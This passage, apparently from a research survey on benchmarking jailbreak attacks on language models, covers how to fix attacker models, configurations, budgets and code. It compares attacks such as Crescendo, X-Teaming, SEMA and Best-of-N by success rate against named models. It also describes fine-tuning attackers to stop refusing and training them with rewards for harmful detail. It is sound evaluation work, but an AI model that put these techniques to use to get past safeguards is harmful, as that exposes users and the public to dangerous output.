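*Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) compares single-turn attacks at equal numbers of target calls. It uses Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in every attack that needs an attacker model, then repeats the evaluation with Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3. He, Wen and colleagues chose open weights to avoid depending on a provider's safety filters, and two models of similar size to limit the influence of attacker capability on the results. Because both models have about seven billion parameters, the second evaluation tests whether the results depend on the model family. Testing whether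 they depend on attacker strength would require a much larger or smaller second model.

The main drawback is that a fixed model falls further behind as targets improve. By the estimates above, its success rates will approach zero, making newer targets hard to tell apart. A strong enough open-weight model delays this problem but needs more computing power than some academic groups could afford.

An ordinary instruction-tuned model may also refuse to write attack messages because of its safety training. Panfilov and colleagues note that earlier studies often avoided this by choosing models with little safety training, such as Vicuna-13B. These models may be weak in other ways. Panfilov and colleagues instead used fine-tuning to remove the refusals, which widens the choice of models. But the fine-tuned model is a new attacker with its own weights, so another team could not reproduce it from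 the original model's name alone.

### A hosted frontier model

A model that runs on a provider's servers can be much stronger than one a research group could run itself. This matters most when testing the newest targets. All the frontier models that Panfilov and colleagues attacked scored higher on MMLU-Pro than the best of their 22 attackers, which reached about 62%. The researchers attribute Crescendo's original success to its use of GPT-4 as the attacker, because Crescendo did worse than the single-turn attacks PAIR and TAP when all three had the same attacker models and number of queries.

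However, the provider controls the model and can change its weights, add a filter or close the service. Its terms may also forbid jailbreak research. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), a single-turn benchmark from an industry consortium, left closed models out of its first release partly because terms of service may prohibit adversarial testing. It selected ten open-weight systems to test through the hosting company Together AI, but two never completed the evaluation because the company changed its range of models shortly after the selection. Those two were targets, but a study could lose its attacker in the same way, and later studies could then no longer use that attacker for comparison.

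Price also influences the choice. Jigsaw Puzzle, an attack that splits a request across several messages, originally used GPT-4-turbo for the splitting, but Feng and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to save money. Anyone comparing their Jigsaw Puzzle results with the original paper's is also comparing two attacker models.

A hosted model works best as an additional attacker, alongside one that researchers can archive. If the provider withdraws the hosted model, others can still repeat the results obtained with the archived one.

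### A model trained to attack

SEMA trains its attacker for the task instead of relying on general capability. Feng and colleagues first fine-tune an ordinary open-weight model on attack plans it has written itself, so that it stops refusing and uses a consistent format. They then apply reinforcement learning. The model writes plans, a practice target responds to them, and GPT-4.1-mini scores the last reply. Replies score higher when they match the original request and contain specific, harmful detail.

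The resulting attacker writes all its messages, up to seven, before the conversation begins. This helps standardisation because the same set of conversations can go to every target, and any difference in success then comes from the targets and the judge. However, the attacker cannot respond to a partial answer or a refusal.

The version of SEMA trained from Llama-3.1-8B succeeded on an average of 75.0% of 159 HarmBench requests against three targets, compared with 40.9% for Crescendo, according to HarmBench's classifier. Part of that gap may come from how the researchers ran Crescendo. They generated its messages in conversations with GPT-4.1-mini and replayed them to each target, so Crescendo couldn't adapt to the replies of the other two. Against GPT-4.1-mini, Crescendo's success rate was 47.8%, still far below SEMA's 79.8%.

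The attacker's size mattered less after training, though this depended on the judge. Against GPT-4o, attackers with 3, 8 and 14 billion parameters had attack success rates of 69.2%, 76.7% and 77.4% under HarmBench's classifier, and 46.5%, 47.2% and 64.8% under a stricter judge built on GPT-4o-mini. A team using HarmBench's classifier might conclude that the 8-billion model was good enough, but the 14-billion model is clearly better under the stricter judge.

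A specialised attacker's success rate may also depend on the models used in its training. ADV-LLM, a single-turn attacker trained against Llama-3-8B, succeeded on 69.2% of the HarmBench requests against the closely related Llama-3.1-8B, 29.6% against GPT-4.1-mini, and none against the reasoning model gpt-oss-20B. If ADV-LLM were the reference attacker, Llama models would look unusually weak.

SEMA transferred better. The 8-billion version was trained from Llama-3.1-8B, practised against it and was later tested on it. GPT-4.1-mini was both the training judge and a test target. These overlaps could favour the attacker, but it did almost as well against Qwen2.5-3B and GPT-4o, which were not used in training. Its lead was much smaller on gpt-oss-20B, where a version trained from Qwen2.5-7B reached 39.0% and Crescendo reached 35.2%. Under the stricter judge, both scored 15.1%.

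Panfilov and colleagues warn that their capability measure may not predict the strength of trained attackers, since training could turn a generally weak model into a strong attacker. They also cite evidence that attackers trained against one target often do poorly against newer ones. A team considering SEMA as a reference would therefore need to test it on model families that weren't used in its training, and repeat that test as new families appear.

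To serve as a shared reference, such an attacker would have to be one particular set of trained weights rather than a training procedure. Feng and colleagues report that training can settle on different conversational approaches even with the same starting model and practice target, so two groups that ran the published code could end up with different attackers.

### A panel of attackers

A study can also run several attackers of different strengths and report a success rate for each. If a target has the lowest rate against all of them, the conclusion that it is the most robust does not depend on any one of them. If the order changes, as it did between Mistral Small and Mistral Large, readers can see that results from one attacker alone would have been misleading.

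A panel of attackers also helps when success rates are near zero or 100%. Researchers can use a strong attacker to compare robust targets that a weak one rarely breaks, and a weak attacker to compare vulnerable targets that a strong one nearly always breaks. As targets improve, researchers can add a stronger attacker and keep an older one for a few years so that new results can be compared with earlier ones.

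Each added attacker increases the number of target calls. With three attackers, 159 requests and 20 target calls per request, a study needs up to 9,540 calls per target. Testing the extra attackers on fewer requests saves money, but the 15-task comparison shows that a small set can easily produce rank changes that may be due to chance. The attackers also need to differ in both strength and model family, because two models of the same size from different companies cannot show the effect of strength, and two sizes from one family may share its weaknesses.

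Researchers should keep each attacker's success rate separate, because counting a request as a successful jailbreak when any attacker in a panel succeeds gives the panel more tries than a single attacker gets.

For most comparisons of targets, a reasonable minimum is to run two attacker models, an archived open-weight model and a clearly stronger model, on the full list of requests, with the rest of the program unchanged. A short pilot can check that the first model's success rates are not close to 0% or 100%.

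### Failures that make a target look safer

When an attacker model refuses its task, the program may send the refusal to the target as if it were an attack message. The target replies, the judge finds nothing harmful and the study records a failed attack. Suppose an attacker refuses 40 of 200 requests and succeeds on 80 of the other 160. The published attack success rate could be 40% or 50%, depending on whether the study counts the refused requests. If the attacker refuses mainly in one category, such as weapons, the target will look especially robust there.

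Refusals can prevent an attacker from learning during training. When Feng and colleagues skipped the first stage of SEMA's training with Llama-3.2-3B, the model kept refusing to write attacks and learned nothing. Occasional refusals are harder to notice in the training records than a complete failure like this, so the program needs to check the attacker's messages before sending them and record how many it rejected. Refusals are also worth checking for when a stronger attacker does worse than a weaker one, as happened with Crescendo and the Mistral models.

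An attacker can fail without the target refusing if the conversation drifts to a harmless topic. When Feng and colleagues ran ActorAttack on HarmBench requests against gpt-oss-20B, 91.7% of the model's last replies contained no standard refusal phrase, but the strict judge rated only 3.2% as harmful. They describe one conversation that started from a request about identity theft and ended with a question about modern security practices. A large gap between these two rates may mean that the attacker stopped pursuing the original request.

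Researchers may not notice when a hosted attacker changes under the same name, whereas its removal causes an obvious error. They can check for changes by running the attacker against the same open-weight target, with fixed settings, at the beginning and end of the study. If the attacker's success rate moves by more than chance would explain and the judge has not changed, the attacker probably has. Recording the date of each run helps identify the affected results.

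### When the attacker model is also a target

Using the same model as both attacker and target can make the target look less robust than it is. Some attacks improve their prompts by testing them on a model, and the finished prompts may work better on that model than on others. Researchers can cause the same bias by choosing the attack settings that work best on one of the targets.

MLCommons had a rule against evaluating models that had been used to create or tune the attacks. After collecting the results, Maple and colleagues discovered an exception. One attack had used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to generate prompts, and one of the eight evaluated systems was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-Turbo, a compressed version of the same model. The Turbo version was also one of the three models used to select the attack configurations. The researchers had compared different configurations of each attack on these three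 models with about 15 development prompts, and kept the ones with the highest success rates.

Maple and colleagues kept both the system and the attack, and disclosed the overlap. They warn that it may have exaggerated the system's Resilience Gap, the benchmark's measure of how far safety falls under attack. They also calculated how much the affected attack could matter. It supplied about one eleventh of the results, so if $R$ is the system's overall rate of unsafe replies under attack, $a$ is the rate for this attack and $b$ is the average for the other ten, then

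$$R = \frac{a + 10b}{11}, \qquad R - b = \frac{a - R}{10} \le \frac{1 - R}{10}.$$

If $R$ were 30%, removing the attack could lower it by at most seven points. Maple and colleagues report that the largest possible change would not have changed the system's grade.

This limit covers only the attack whose prompts the model generated. The model also helped choose configurations for the other attacks, and removing one attack does not remove its influence on the rest. Measuring that influence would require choosing the configurations again without the model and repeating the tests.

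Before running any tests for version 1.1, MLCommons plans to check candidate systems against a recorded list of the models that generate attacks or judge replies. It will match them by checkpoint, meaning the exact trained weights, because a hosting company may offer the same weights under another name. The list should also include models that only helped select configurations. Studies of multi-turn attackers can apply the same check to practice targets and to models that plan the conversation or summarise it for the attacker.

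### The settings that identify an attacker model

A name such as "Qwen2.5-7B" leaves several settings open. The following fields identify the model closely enough for another team to run it again.

| Field | What to record |
|---|---|
| Checkpoint | The exact release, any further fine-tuning, and a hash (a digital fingerprint) of the weight files |
| Quantisation | The numerical precision of the weights and the method used to compress them |
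| Serving software | The program and its version, and the format in which messages reach the model; for a hosted model, the provider, the full model identifier and the dates of use |
| System prompt | The exact version of the standing instructions, including any that the software or provider adds |
| Sampling settings | Temperature, any limits on which tokens the model may choose, and the maximum length of a message |
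| Seeds | The starting number for the random choices in each run, and the number of runs |

Quantisation stores a model's weights with fewer digits to save memory, which can change its output slightly. For example, the Turbo model in the MLCommons benchmark used 8-bit numbers. A quantised model counts as the same model as the original in the overlap check, but reproducing an attacker requires treating the two as different models and recording them separately.

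Sampling settings vary widely between studies. Chen and colleagues set the temperature to 0 for all their models to remove randomness. Feng and colleagues trained SEMA's attacker at a temperature of 1, which makes its plans more varied. A temperature of 0 makes a run easier to repeat, but the attacker may also repeat an unsuccessful message after a restart.

A seed makes the random choices repeatable only if the software and hardware also behave the same way, and some hosted services do not let users set a seed. Even with a fixed seed, a live attacker's messages will diverge between runs as soon as the target replies differently. Running the attack several times with different seeds shows how much the success rate varies by chance, which a single run cannot show.

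Many attackers contain more than one model, and each model needs its own set of these records. In the X-Teaming configuration that Feng and colleagues used, GPT-4o planned the attack, while Qwen2.5-32B wrote and revised the messages. R³ uses a second model to maintain the attacker's notes. Novikova and colleagues replaced both models at once, so their comparison cannot show how much each contributed to the 18-point gain from Mistral Large.

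## Fixing the attacker's instructions, strategies and code

A reference attacker needs the same instructions and surrounding code in every study, as well as the same model and sampling settings. The instructions guide what the model writes, and the code determines what happens after each reply, so two teams can use the same model and settings and still have different attackers. A team could avoid most of the work of keeping these the same by sending every target the same stored conversations instead of running a live attacker.

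### Stored conversations or a live attacker

*MultiBreak* is a large collection of 10,389 scripted conversations, each two to six turns long, covering 2,665 distinct harmful requests. Its builders fine-tuned three open-weight models to write conversations, tested these on other models, and had automated judges score the replies. They kept the conversations that succeeded often and stayed close to the original request, rewrote those that worked on some models but not others, and discarded the rest. Before the next round, they retrained the three models on the successful conversations.

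A stored set of attack messages doesn't change, so a study five years later can send exactly the same words. It also doesn't need an attacker model at test time, which could refuse the task or be withdrawn by its provider. The target's replies still vary, so more tries can raise the success rate. With Meta's safety classifier Llama Guard as the judge, MultiBreak's conversations succeeded against Llama-3.1-8B 68.2% of the time with one try each and 93.8% with ten.

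The choice of stored conversations can change which target looks weakest. With Llama Guard as the judge, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B was the most vulnerable of five targets on MultiBreak's conversations, at 83.3%, but the least vulnerable on conversations that human red-teamers had written against other systems, at 29.3%. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the five targets ranked in the same order on both sets, so the judge probably contributed to the disagreement.

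The main weakness of a script is that it can't adapt to an unexpected reply, whereas a live attacker could reword the next question. Suppose a script for the bookshop chatbot first asks which characters quarrelled with the victim, and then asks which of the two had no alibi. The second question only makes sense if the chatbot named two characters. If it named five or declined to answer, it may respond harmlessly just because the question doesn't fit the conversation, and the study would record a failed attack.

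*Many-Turn Jailbreaking* (2025) added follow-up questions to 320 HarmBench requests and found relevant follow-ups hard to write in advance, because a good one ideally depends on the target's first reply. MultiBreak reports that its conversations stay coherent from turn to turn, but a prewritten script cannot change course after a refusal.

A live attacker with fixed instructions holds only the procedure constant, but it is the better reference for multi-turn robustness because its success rate reflects its ability to recover from refusals, which a real attacker would also have. A stored set is still useful as a second test that takes little compute, especially for comparing successive versions of one model, where any change in the result must come from the target, its sampling or the judge.

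### What to fix in a live attacker

| Part | What to fix |
|---|---|
| Instructions | The full text given to each of the attacker's models, including the text for planning and rewriting |
| Worked examples | The sample conversations in the instructions, and their order |
| Strategy pool | The strategies themselves, how many the attacker may use per request, and in what order |
| Memory across requests | What the attacker carries from one request to the next, and what it knows at the start of each target |
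| Planning | Which messages the attacker drafts before the conversation and which it writes during it |
| Feedback | What the attacker sees after each turn, such as the full reply, a refusal flag, a score or written criticism |

A team can keep all of this constant without publishing it.

When a model writes the attack strategies, teams that generate their own will attack with different plans. In X-Teaming, a model invents a persona, a context, an approach and a plan for each turn, and the larger budget in MT-JailBench allowed ten such strategies per request. Generating the strategies once and storing them with the attacker gives every team the same set, and the attacker can still adapt its messages to the target's replies.

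If an attacker keeps its memory across requests, the results can depend on the order of testing. An attacker that saves the approaches that worked has more of them at request 150 than at request 1, and a second target would face a better-prepared attacker than the first did. The simplest solution is to clear the memory before each request. If the saved approaches are essential to the attack, the team can build them on separate requests and then freeze them.

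Two attackers can take different next steps after the same reply because they evaluate it differently. If the bookshop chatbot answers, "I'm sorry, I can only say that the murderer is a relative," the apology could make Foot-In-The-Door retry, since its controller looks for standard refusal phrases. Zhang and colleagues' version of Crescendo retries only when the judge gives the lowest of five scores, so it would probably move on and use the clue. X-Teaming advances only if the reply scores higher than every earlier one. Chain of Attack measures how similar the reply is to the harmful request, then compares the result with the same measure for the previous reply and for a reply generated without the conversation history.

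### Which parts change the success rate most

Zhang and colleagues tested the parts separately by swapping them between the five attacks in MT-JailBench. They targeted GPT-4o and allowed at most three retries per turn. They began with Crescendo and replaced its prompt generation with that of each of the other attacks, leaving the rest unchanged. They kept the best version, then repeated the process for prompt refinement and then for flow control.

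Replacing Crescendo's prompt generator with any of the others lowered the success rate substantially, while changing refinement or flow control had moderate effects. The generators from Crescendo and X-Teaming, which write each message during the conversation, did better than those that plan the messages in advance. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this may be because they use the target's replies. If so, stored conversations would also be at a disadvantage, since their messages can't respond to a new target. The generators differ in other ways too, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of planning.

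The design may also favour Crescendo. Each rival generator had to work with Crescendo's refinement and flow control, and the researchers tested only one path through the possible combinations. They reduced Chain of Attack to one planned series of messages and X-Teaming to one strategy, although both normally choose among several.

The winning combination was CrescendoX. Zhang and colleagues also ran it and its two source attacks, Crescendo and X-Teaming, on 21 targets under the same limits, which gives a wider test of the same question. CrescendoX differs from Crescendo only in refinement and flow control, and from X-Teaming only in prompt generation and the strategy behind it.

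| Target | CrescendoX | Crescendo | X-Teaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.3% | 78.6% | 81.8% |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 65.4% | 28.3% | 23.3% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 81.1% | 49.7% | 62.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63.5% | 62.9% | 40.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 24.5% | 30.8% | 3.1% |
| Average of all 21 targets | 71.0% | 55.5% | 50.7% |

On average, changing the generator moved the success rate by 20 points, and changing refinement and flow control together moved it by 16. The effect of changing refinement and flow control was six points on GPT-4o, the target of the swap experiment, but 37 points on Qwen 3.5 Flash, and it was negative on Claude Sonnet 4.5. If a team fixed the attacker's instructions but let each laboratory choose its own retry rules, the results would therefore still be hard to compare.

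A reference attacker may not need a pool of strategies. Zhang and colleagues gave Crescendo's generator and X-Teaming's generator 15 full runs each, with the same refinement and flow control. Crescendo kept one general strategy and relied on random sampling for variety, while X-Teaming used a new strategy in every run. Crescendo reached a high success rate within a few runs, and X-Teaming needed more runs to match it. X-Teaming's opening messages varied somewhat more, but the two attacks were about equally varied over whole conversations. One strategy with several sampled runs is also easier to hold constant and describe than a pool.

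### One configuration or a small set

In a May 2026 paper, Maple and colleagues object to using a single configuration to represent an attack. They tested two attacks, neither of them multi-turn, on three small open-weight targets using 100 HarmBench requests. They ran PAIR in nine configurations, combining three instruction templates with one to three rounds of refinement. They ran bijection learning in 36 configurations, varying the strength of its cipher and the number of examples that teach it.

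They propose two measures to accompany the success rate. Union Coverage (UC) is the share of requests on which at least one configuration succeeds. The Variant Sensitivity Measure (VSM) shows how far the best configuration is above the average one:

$$\mathrm{UC} = \frac{\left|\bigcup_{v} S(v)\right|}{|P|}, \qquad \mathrm{VSM} = \frac{\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{best}} - \mathrm{ASR}_{\text{mean}}}{\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{best}}}.$$

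Here $P$ is the set of requests and $S(v)$ is the subset on which configuration $v$ succeeds. A VSM of 0 means all configurations do equally well.

| Attack | Target | Mean | Best | Union Coverage | Gap between best and union | VSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | Mistral-7B | 39.7% | 69% | 88% | 19 points | 0.43 |
| PAIR | Qwen3-0.6B | 51.6% | 75% | 93% | 18 points | 0.31 |
| Bijection learning | Mistral-7B | 15.9% | 81% | 100% | 19 points | 0.80 |
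| Bijection learning | Qwen3-0.6B | 7.1% | 52% | 85% | 33 points | 0.86 |
| Bijection learning | Llama-3.1-8B | 2.7% | 17% | 43% | 26 points | 0.84 |

Maple and colleagues conclude that different configurations expose different weaknesses, and that defenders who look only at the best one will miss many of them. The gaps of 18 to 33 points are large, but part of each may come from the extra tries. On Mistral-7B, the three PAIR templates with three rounds succeeded on 53%, 55% and 69% of requests. If their successes had been unrelated, at least one template would have succeeded on

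$$1 - 0.47 \times 0.45 \times 0.31 \approx 93\%$$

of requests, slightly more than the actual 88%. The union therefore does not show that each template reaches requests that the others cannot. Running the best template three times would have provided the missing comparison.

The bijection results raise the same doubt. On all three targets, the "cipher" in the best configuration left all 26 letters unchanged. Six such configurations, differing only in the number of examples, together succeeded on 95% of requests against Mistral-7B. The other 30 configurations added only five percentage points.

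The VSM also depends on which configurations the researchers include. On Mistral-7B, it is 0.80 across all 36 configurations but 0.19 across the six that left the letters unchanged, where the mean is about 66%. Two papers could report very different values for the same attack because one tested more settings that hardly ever work.

A single reference configuration may still be adequate for comparing targets. All nine PAIR configurations succeeded more often against Qwen3-0.6B than against Mistral-7B, so any one of them would have given the same order. Every bijection configuration that separated the two targets succeeded more often against Mistral-7B. In this case, the ranking depended on the choice of attack but not on its settings, although two small models are weak evidence for a general rule.

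Testing one configuration is not enough to estimate how many requests some attacker could get fulfilled. Maple and colleagues accept that the best configuration's result is a meaningful measure of the strongest attack tested, and they ask researchers to also publish the results for the others. But testing every configuration of a multi-turn attacker is rarely practical. With 36 configurations, 100 requests and 20 target calls per request, testing one target could take 72,000 calls.

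The evidence supports using a small fixed set of configurations, perhaps two or three, that attack in clearly different ways. As with a panel of attacker models, researchers need to publish a separate success rate for each one. They can also report the share of test cases where at least one configuration succeeds, if every study uses the same set and budget.

### Choosing configurations without using the test requests

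If researchers choose the attacker's settings by trying many configurations on the test requests, and then publish the highest success rate, part of that rate comes from luck. For example, if nine configurations each have a true success rate of 50% and their results vary independently, the best of the nine would score about 56% on average on 159 requests. On new requests, that configuration would score around 50%.

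For its single-turn benchmark, MLCommons kept selection and testing separate. It chose its configurations using about 15 development prompts, roughly one per category of harm, and none of these were among the 264 prompts used for the published results. Both people and language models judged three models' replies to the development prompts.

Fifteen prompts are few for choosing a configuration. One prompt changes the success rate on a model by 6.7 points, and the best of the nine equal configurations above would score about 69% on a set that small. The published rate avoids this inflation because it comes from separate test prompts, but the team could still pick a mediocre configuration by chance. Using three models reduces that risk. Using the 100 development behaviours in HarmBench would reduce it further but require more runs.

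Development requests also have to differ in substance from the test requests. MultiBreak removed near-duplicates from four existing multi-turn collections, and each kept at most 76% of its requests. A team that draws development requests from one collection and test requests from another could therefore accidentally tune the attacker on the test. Checking the two lists for similar meaning, as well as identical wording, would catch most cases.

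Selection and testing can easily overlap, as they did for CrescendoX. Zhang and colleagues chose its parts by how well they worked against GPT-4o on 159 HarmBench requests, then tested the combination on GPT-4o and 20 other models using the same requests. The gains on the other models are good evidence that the combination works on different targets, but showing that it works equally well on new requests would require a separate set.

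The team building a reference attacker can write down the candidate configurations, the development requests and the selection rule before it starts. After choosing a configuration, the team freezes it and gives it a version number. Any later improvement becomes a new version.

### Checking the code against the published attack

A new implementation of an attack may behave differently from the original, as the versions of Crescendo in AJAR and PyRIT did. In *Jailbreak Foundry*, Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested how closely new code can match published results. They built a system in which one language model turns a paper into a plan, a second writes the code, and a third compares the code with the plan line by line. They then ran each attack with the original paper's target, requests and settings, and with its judge where they could.

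Across 30 attacks, the new success rates were on average 0.26 points higher than the published ones. This average understates the error because copies that did too well cancel out copies that did too badly. Ignoring direction, the new rates typically differed from the published ones by 5.7 points, and the differences ranged from 16 points below to 20 above.

The repair process also raised the average. When a copy fell more than ten points short of the published rate, a second coding system looked for the cause and tried to fix it. It did not do this for copies that exceeded the published rate. For the six attacks with the largest shortfalls, the repairs reduced the average gap from 16.2 to 7.6 points, which raised the average over all 30 by about 1.7 points.

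A success rate higher than the original's can also mean that the code implements a different attacker. The copy of SATA-MLM, which exceeded its original by 20 points, had stronger retries and produced fewer invalid prompts. These changes may help someone who wants a strong attack, but if the copy serves as a baseline, new attacks have to beat a stronger attack than the one in the original paper.

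Only five of the 30 attacks are multi-turn, and none of those is among the five in MT-JailBench. The copies of these multi-turn attacks matched the published rates or exceeded them by up to five points. But four of the five had published rates of 95% or more, so a copy could differ a lot from the original and still score close to 100%. Running both against a harder target would better test whether they are equally strong.

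A written description is a poor way to share a complicated attacker. Fang and colleagues reproduced five attacks with and without the original code. The average success rate was 66.5% from the paper alone and 86.3% with the code, compared with 77.0% in the original papers. For GTA, the only multi-turn attack of the five, using the code raised the success rate by 48.6 percentage points. Fang and colleagues attribute these gains mostly to small details that the papers leave out, such as default values and prompt formats.

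Bugs can have effects of a similar size. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), a toolkit for testing robustness to jailbreaks, corrected errors in how existing programs divide text into tokens and format messages. In tests of GCG on Llama 2 7B, the corrections raised success rates by up to 28% with the same attack, target weights and requests. Some of the errors involve token sequences that no typed message could produce, and these errors matter less for an attacker that writes ordinary sentences.

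*AdversariaLLM* describes other errors that could affect any multi-turn test. To save time, researchers often have a model answer many prompts in one batch. Even with random sampling turned off, Llama 3.1 8B running on standard software gave the same 256-token reply to a prompt in a batch as to that prompt alone only 19% of the time, compared with 71% for the toolkit's corrected version. In a conversation, a changed first reply can change every message after it. Some message formats also insert the current date, so the target may receive different text if researchers repeat the test a month later. The toolkit stores every token sent to the target, which makes such changes visible.

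Deliberate changes to an attack need the same attention as accidental ones. Zhang and colleagues had to simplify several of their five attacks so that parts could be swapped between them. Foot-In-The-Door kept only one of its two methods for refining prompts. Chain of Attack could no longer return to an earlier turn or loop until it succeeded or ran out of resources. ActorBreaker used one actor instead of several. Crescendo needed no comparable cuts to its prompt generation or refinement. The results are valid for these versions, but a low score for "Foot-In-The-Door refinement" is weak evidence about the refinement method that the researchers left out.

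Before adopting an attacker as a reference, a team can repeat one published experiment with the original target, requests, judge and budget, and investigate if the success rate is much higher or lower than the published one. A mismatch can have causes other than faulty code. MLCommons could not reproduce some published success rates, and gives different definitions of success and newer, less susceptible targets as possible reasons. The original target may also no longer be available.

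A second check avoids this problem by replacing the target and the judge with a file of stored replies and scores. The file can include a clear refusal, a partial answer, an empty reply and a success. The controller should always make the same decisions when given the same inputs. The team can compare those decisions step by step with the original code or the paper, and check that the attacker model receives the right history and feedback. Repeating the test after every code change shows whether an update that seemed harmless has changed the attacker.

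## Setting the budget

Two teams that run the same attacker code can still get different success rates if one lets the attacker try for longer. The budget is the set of limits on how much the attacker may do for each harmful request. If a paper reports only one of these limits, readers cannot tell how many chances the attacker had.

### What each limit controls

| Limit | What it restricts | What it leaves open |
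|---|---|---|
| Turns | The length of the conversation that the target sees | Any number of retries and restarts |
| Retries | New tries at the same turn | New conversations |
| Restarts | New conversations for the same request | Retries within each conversation |
| Strategies | Different plans for the same request | Repeated runs of one plan |
| Target calls | All replies that the target generates | Drafts that the attacker writes and discards |
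| Attacker calls | Outputs from the attacker model | Fixed templates and random changes to a prompt, which need no attacker model |
| Tokens | The amount of text that the models read and write | Many short calls or a few long ones |

A turn limit fixes little by itself because it covers only the exchanges that stay in the history. If an attacker may hold $C$ conversations of up to $T$ turns, with up to $R$ retries per turn, the largest number of target calls is

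$$B_{\max} = C \times T \times (1 + R).$$

MT-JailBench limited all five of its attacks to five turns. A prepared script with no retries would need five target calls. With the settings from its original publication, Crescendo could retry each turn ten times, which allows $1 \times 5 \times 11 = 55$ calls. X-Teaming could try ten strategies, each in a new conversation with three retries per turn, which allows $10 \times 5 \times 4 = 200$. A paper could describe any of these as a five-turn attack. Zhang and colleagues stopped both attacks earlier by adding an overall cap of 50 interactions (roughly, target calls).

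In their limited setting, five turns with three retries each allow $5 \times 4 = 20$ target calls, but the cap of ten interactions takes effect first. Reaching the fifth turn takes at least five calls, which leaves at most five retries for the whole conversation. If the target refuses often, the attacker may use four calls on each of the first two turns, and the remaining two calls can take it no further than the fourth turn. The cap therefore shortens conversations with targets that refuse early.

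### How MT-JailBench's attacks did with a smaller budget

The table gives each attack's success rate first with its original settings and up to 50 interactions, then in the limited setting, which also did not allow restarts.

| Target | Crescendo | Chain of Attack | ActorBreaker | Foot-In-The-Door | X-Teaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 74.2% → 79.3% | 92.5% → 80.5% | 64.8% → 30.8% | 86.8% → 79.3% | 87.9% → 71.7% |
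| GPT-5 | 24.1% → 24.8% | 81.1% → 45.9% | 35.2% → 15.1% | 71.1% → 65.4% | 56.6% → 31.8% |
| Llama-3-70B | 72.3% → 73.0% | 97.5% → 84.3% | 59.8% → 23.9% | 92.5% → 92.5% | 89.9% → 69.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 61.0% → 57.9% | 83.7% → 62.9% | 52.2% → 25.2% | 93.1% → 88.7% | 76.6% → 45.3% |

On GPT-5, Chain of Attack's success rate fell from 81.1% with the larger budget to 45.9% with the smaller one, while Crescendo's stayed near 24%. Foot-In-The-Door was ten points below Chain of Attack with the larger budget and almost 20 points above it with the smaller one. Each attack used its own judge, so percentages for different attacks are not directly comparable. But each attack kept the same judge under both budgets, so the judges do not explain why the order changed.

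In the limited setting, ActorBreaker lost more than half its successes on every target. It could use only one actor (a person or thing through which it approaches a request) instead of switching between five. X-Teaming went from ten strategies to one, and Chain of Attack from three candidate series of messages to one. Crescendo already used a single strategy, so it lost mainly retries.

The two budgets differ in several limits at once, so the table does not show which limit mattered most. A later experiment in the same paper helps separate their effects by allowing 20 interactions while still limiting the attacker to three retries per turn and no restarts. X-Teaming's results at the three budgets were as follows:

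| Target | 10 interactions, one strategy | 20 interactions, one strategy | 50 interactions, up to ten strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71.7% | 81.8% | 87.9% |
| GPT-5 | 31.8% | 32.7% | 56.6% |
| Llama-3-70B | 69.2% | 74.2% | 89.9% |
| Llama-3-8B | 45.3% | 47.8% | 76.6% |

Doubling the cap within one conversation added about five points on average. Moving to 50 interactions with up to ten strategies added another 19. Starting again with a new plan seems to help X-Teaming more than continuing an unsuccessful conversation, although the move to 50 interactions also raised the number of calls. A reference attacker therefore needs a fixed rule for restarts as well as a fixed total budget.

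### When a smaller budget scores higher

Crescendo did better with the smaller budget on three of the four targets. The difference was about one request out of 159 on GPT-5 and Llama-3-70B, and eight requests on GPT-4o.

Chance could explain all three, because the attacker samples its messages. For success rates of $p_1$ and $p_2$ on the same $n$ requests, and independent outcomes, the standard deviation of the difference between two runs is at most

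$$\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}.$$

The standard error of the difference between success rates of 74.2% and 79.3%, each measured on 159 requests, is 4.7 points, so a gain of five points could easily be noise. Crescendo's results on Llama-3-70B also suggest noise, since its success rate fell from 73.0% with 10 interactions to 68.6% with 20, then rose to 72.3% with 50.

A larger budget can also make an attacker do worse by changing how it uses its calls. With ten retries per turn, Crescendo may use 11 calls on one question that the target keeps refusing, whereas with three retries it moves on after four. The GPT-4o results are consistent with both this explanation and chance, since Crescendo scored 78.6% with 20 interactions and three retries, close to its result with ten interactions.

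Repeating each condition with several seeds would help separate these explanations. Until someone does, differences of about five points in the first table are weak evidence about the budget, and some of Foot-In-The-Door's losses are only slightly larger. Chain of Attack's 35-point loss on GPT-5 is far too large to be this kind of chance variation.

### A shared number of target calls

In August 2026, He and colleagues proposed in *Fair ASR* that all attacks in a comparison should get the same number of target calls. They tested 11 attacks, most of them with up to 100 calls per request. For harmful request $x_i$, let $y_{i,b}$ be the target's reply to the attacker's $b$-th prompt, and let the outcome judge $G$ return 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. With a budget of $B$ calls and $n$ requests,

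$$s_i(B) = \max_{1 \le b \le B} G(x_i, y_{i,b}), \qquad \mathrm{ASR}@B = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i(B).$$

A request counts as a success if any of its first $B$ replies succeeds, and the attack on that request then stops. Calculating the success rate for every number of calls from 1 to $B$ gives a curve instead of a single figure.

Which of two attacks succeeds more often can depend on the budget. TAP uses an attacker model to build a tree of candidate prompts and drops the weaker branches. Best-of-N randomly changes characters in a prompt and needs no attacker model. Against Llama-3.1-8B, TAP succeeded on 60.5% of requests after five calls and Best-of-N on 43.5%, but after 100 calls Best-of-N led by 96.0% to 91.5%. The second gap is only nine requests out of 200, and He et al. warn against ranking attacks by small differences at one budget. However, the same reversal appeared in the average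 over five targets on a second set of requests. TAP led there by 36.4% to 27.2% at five calls, the two tied at 30, and Best-of-N led by 78.6% to 71.6% at 100.

PAIR ranked last of eight attacks at one call, third at five and sixth at 100, so researchers could choose the number of calls at which their own attack looks best. Publishing the whole curve of success rate against number of calls removes much of this freedom. It takes little extra work, because researchers only need to record which call succeeded first.

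He et al. give three reasons for counting target calls. Every attack that works by sending messages makes target calls, whereas some attacks use no attacker model. Providers limit these calls through quotas and may suspend accounts that send many suspicious requests. Researchers can count the calls directly, even when a company doesn't disclose its model's size.

### Counting calls when the target keeps the history

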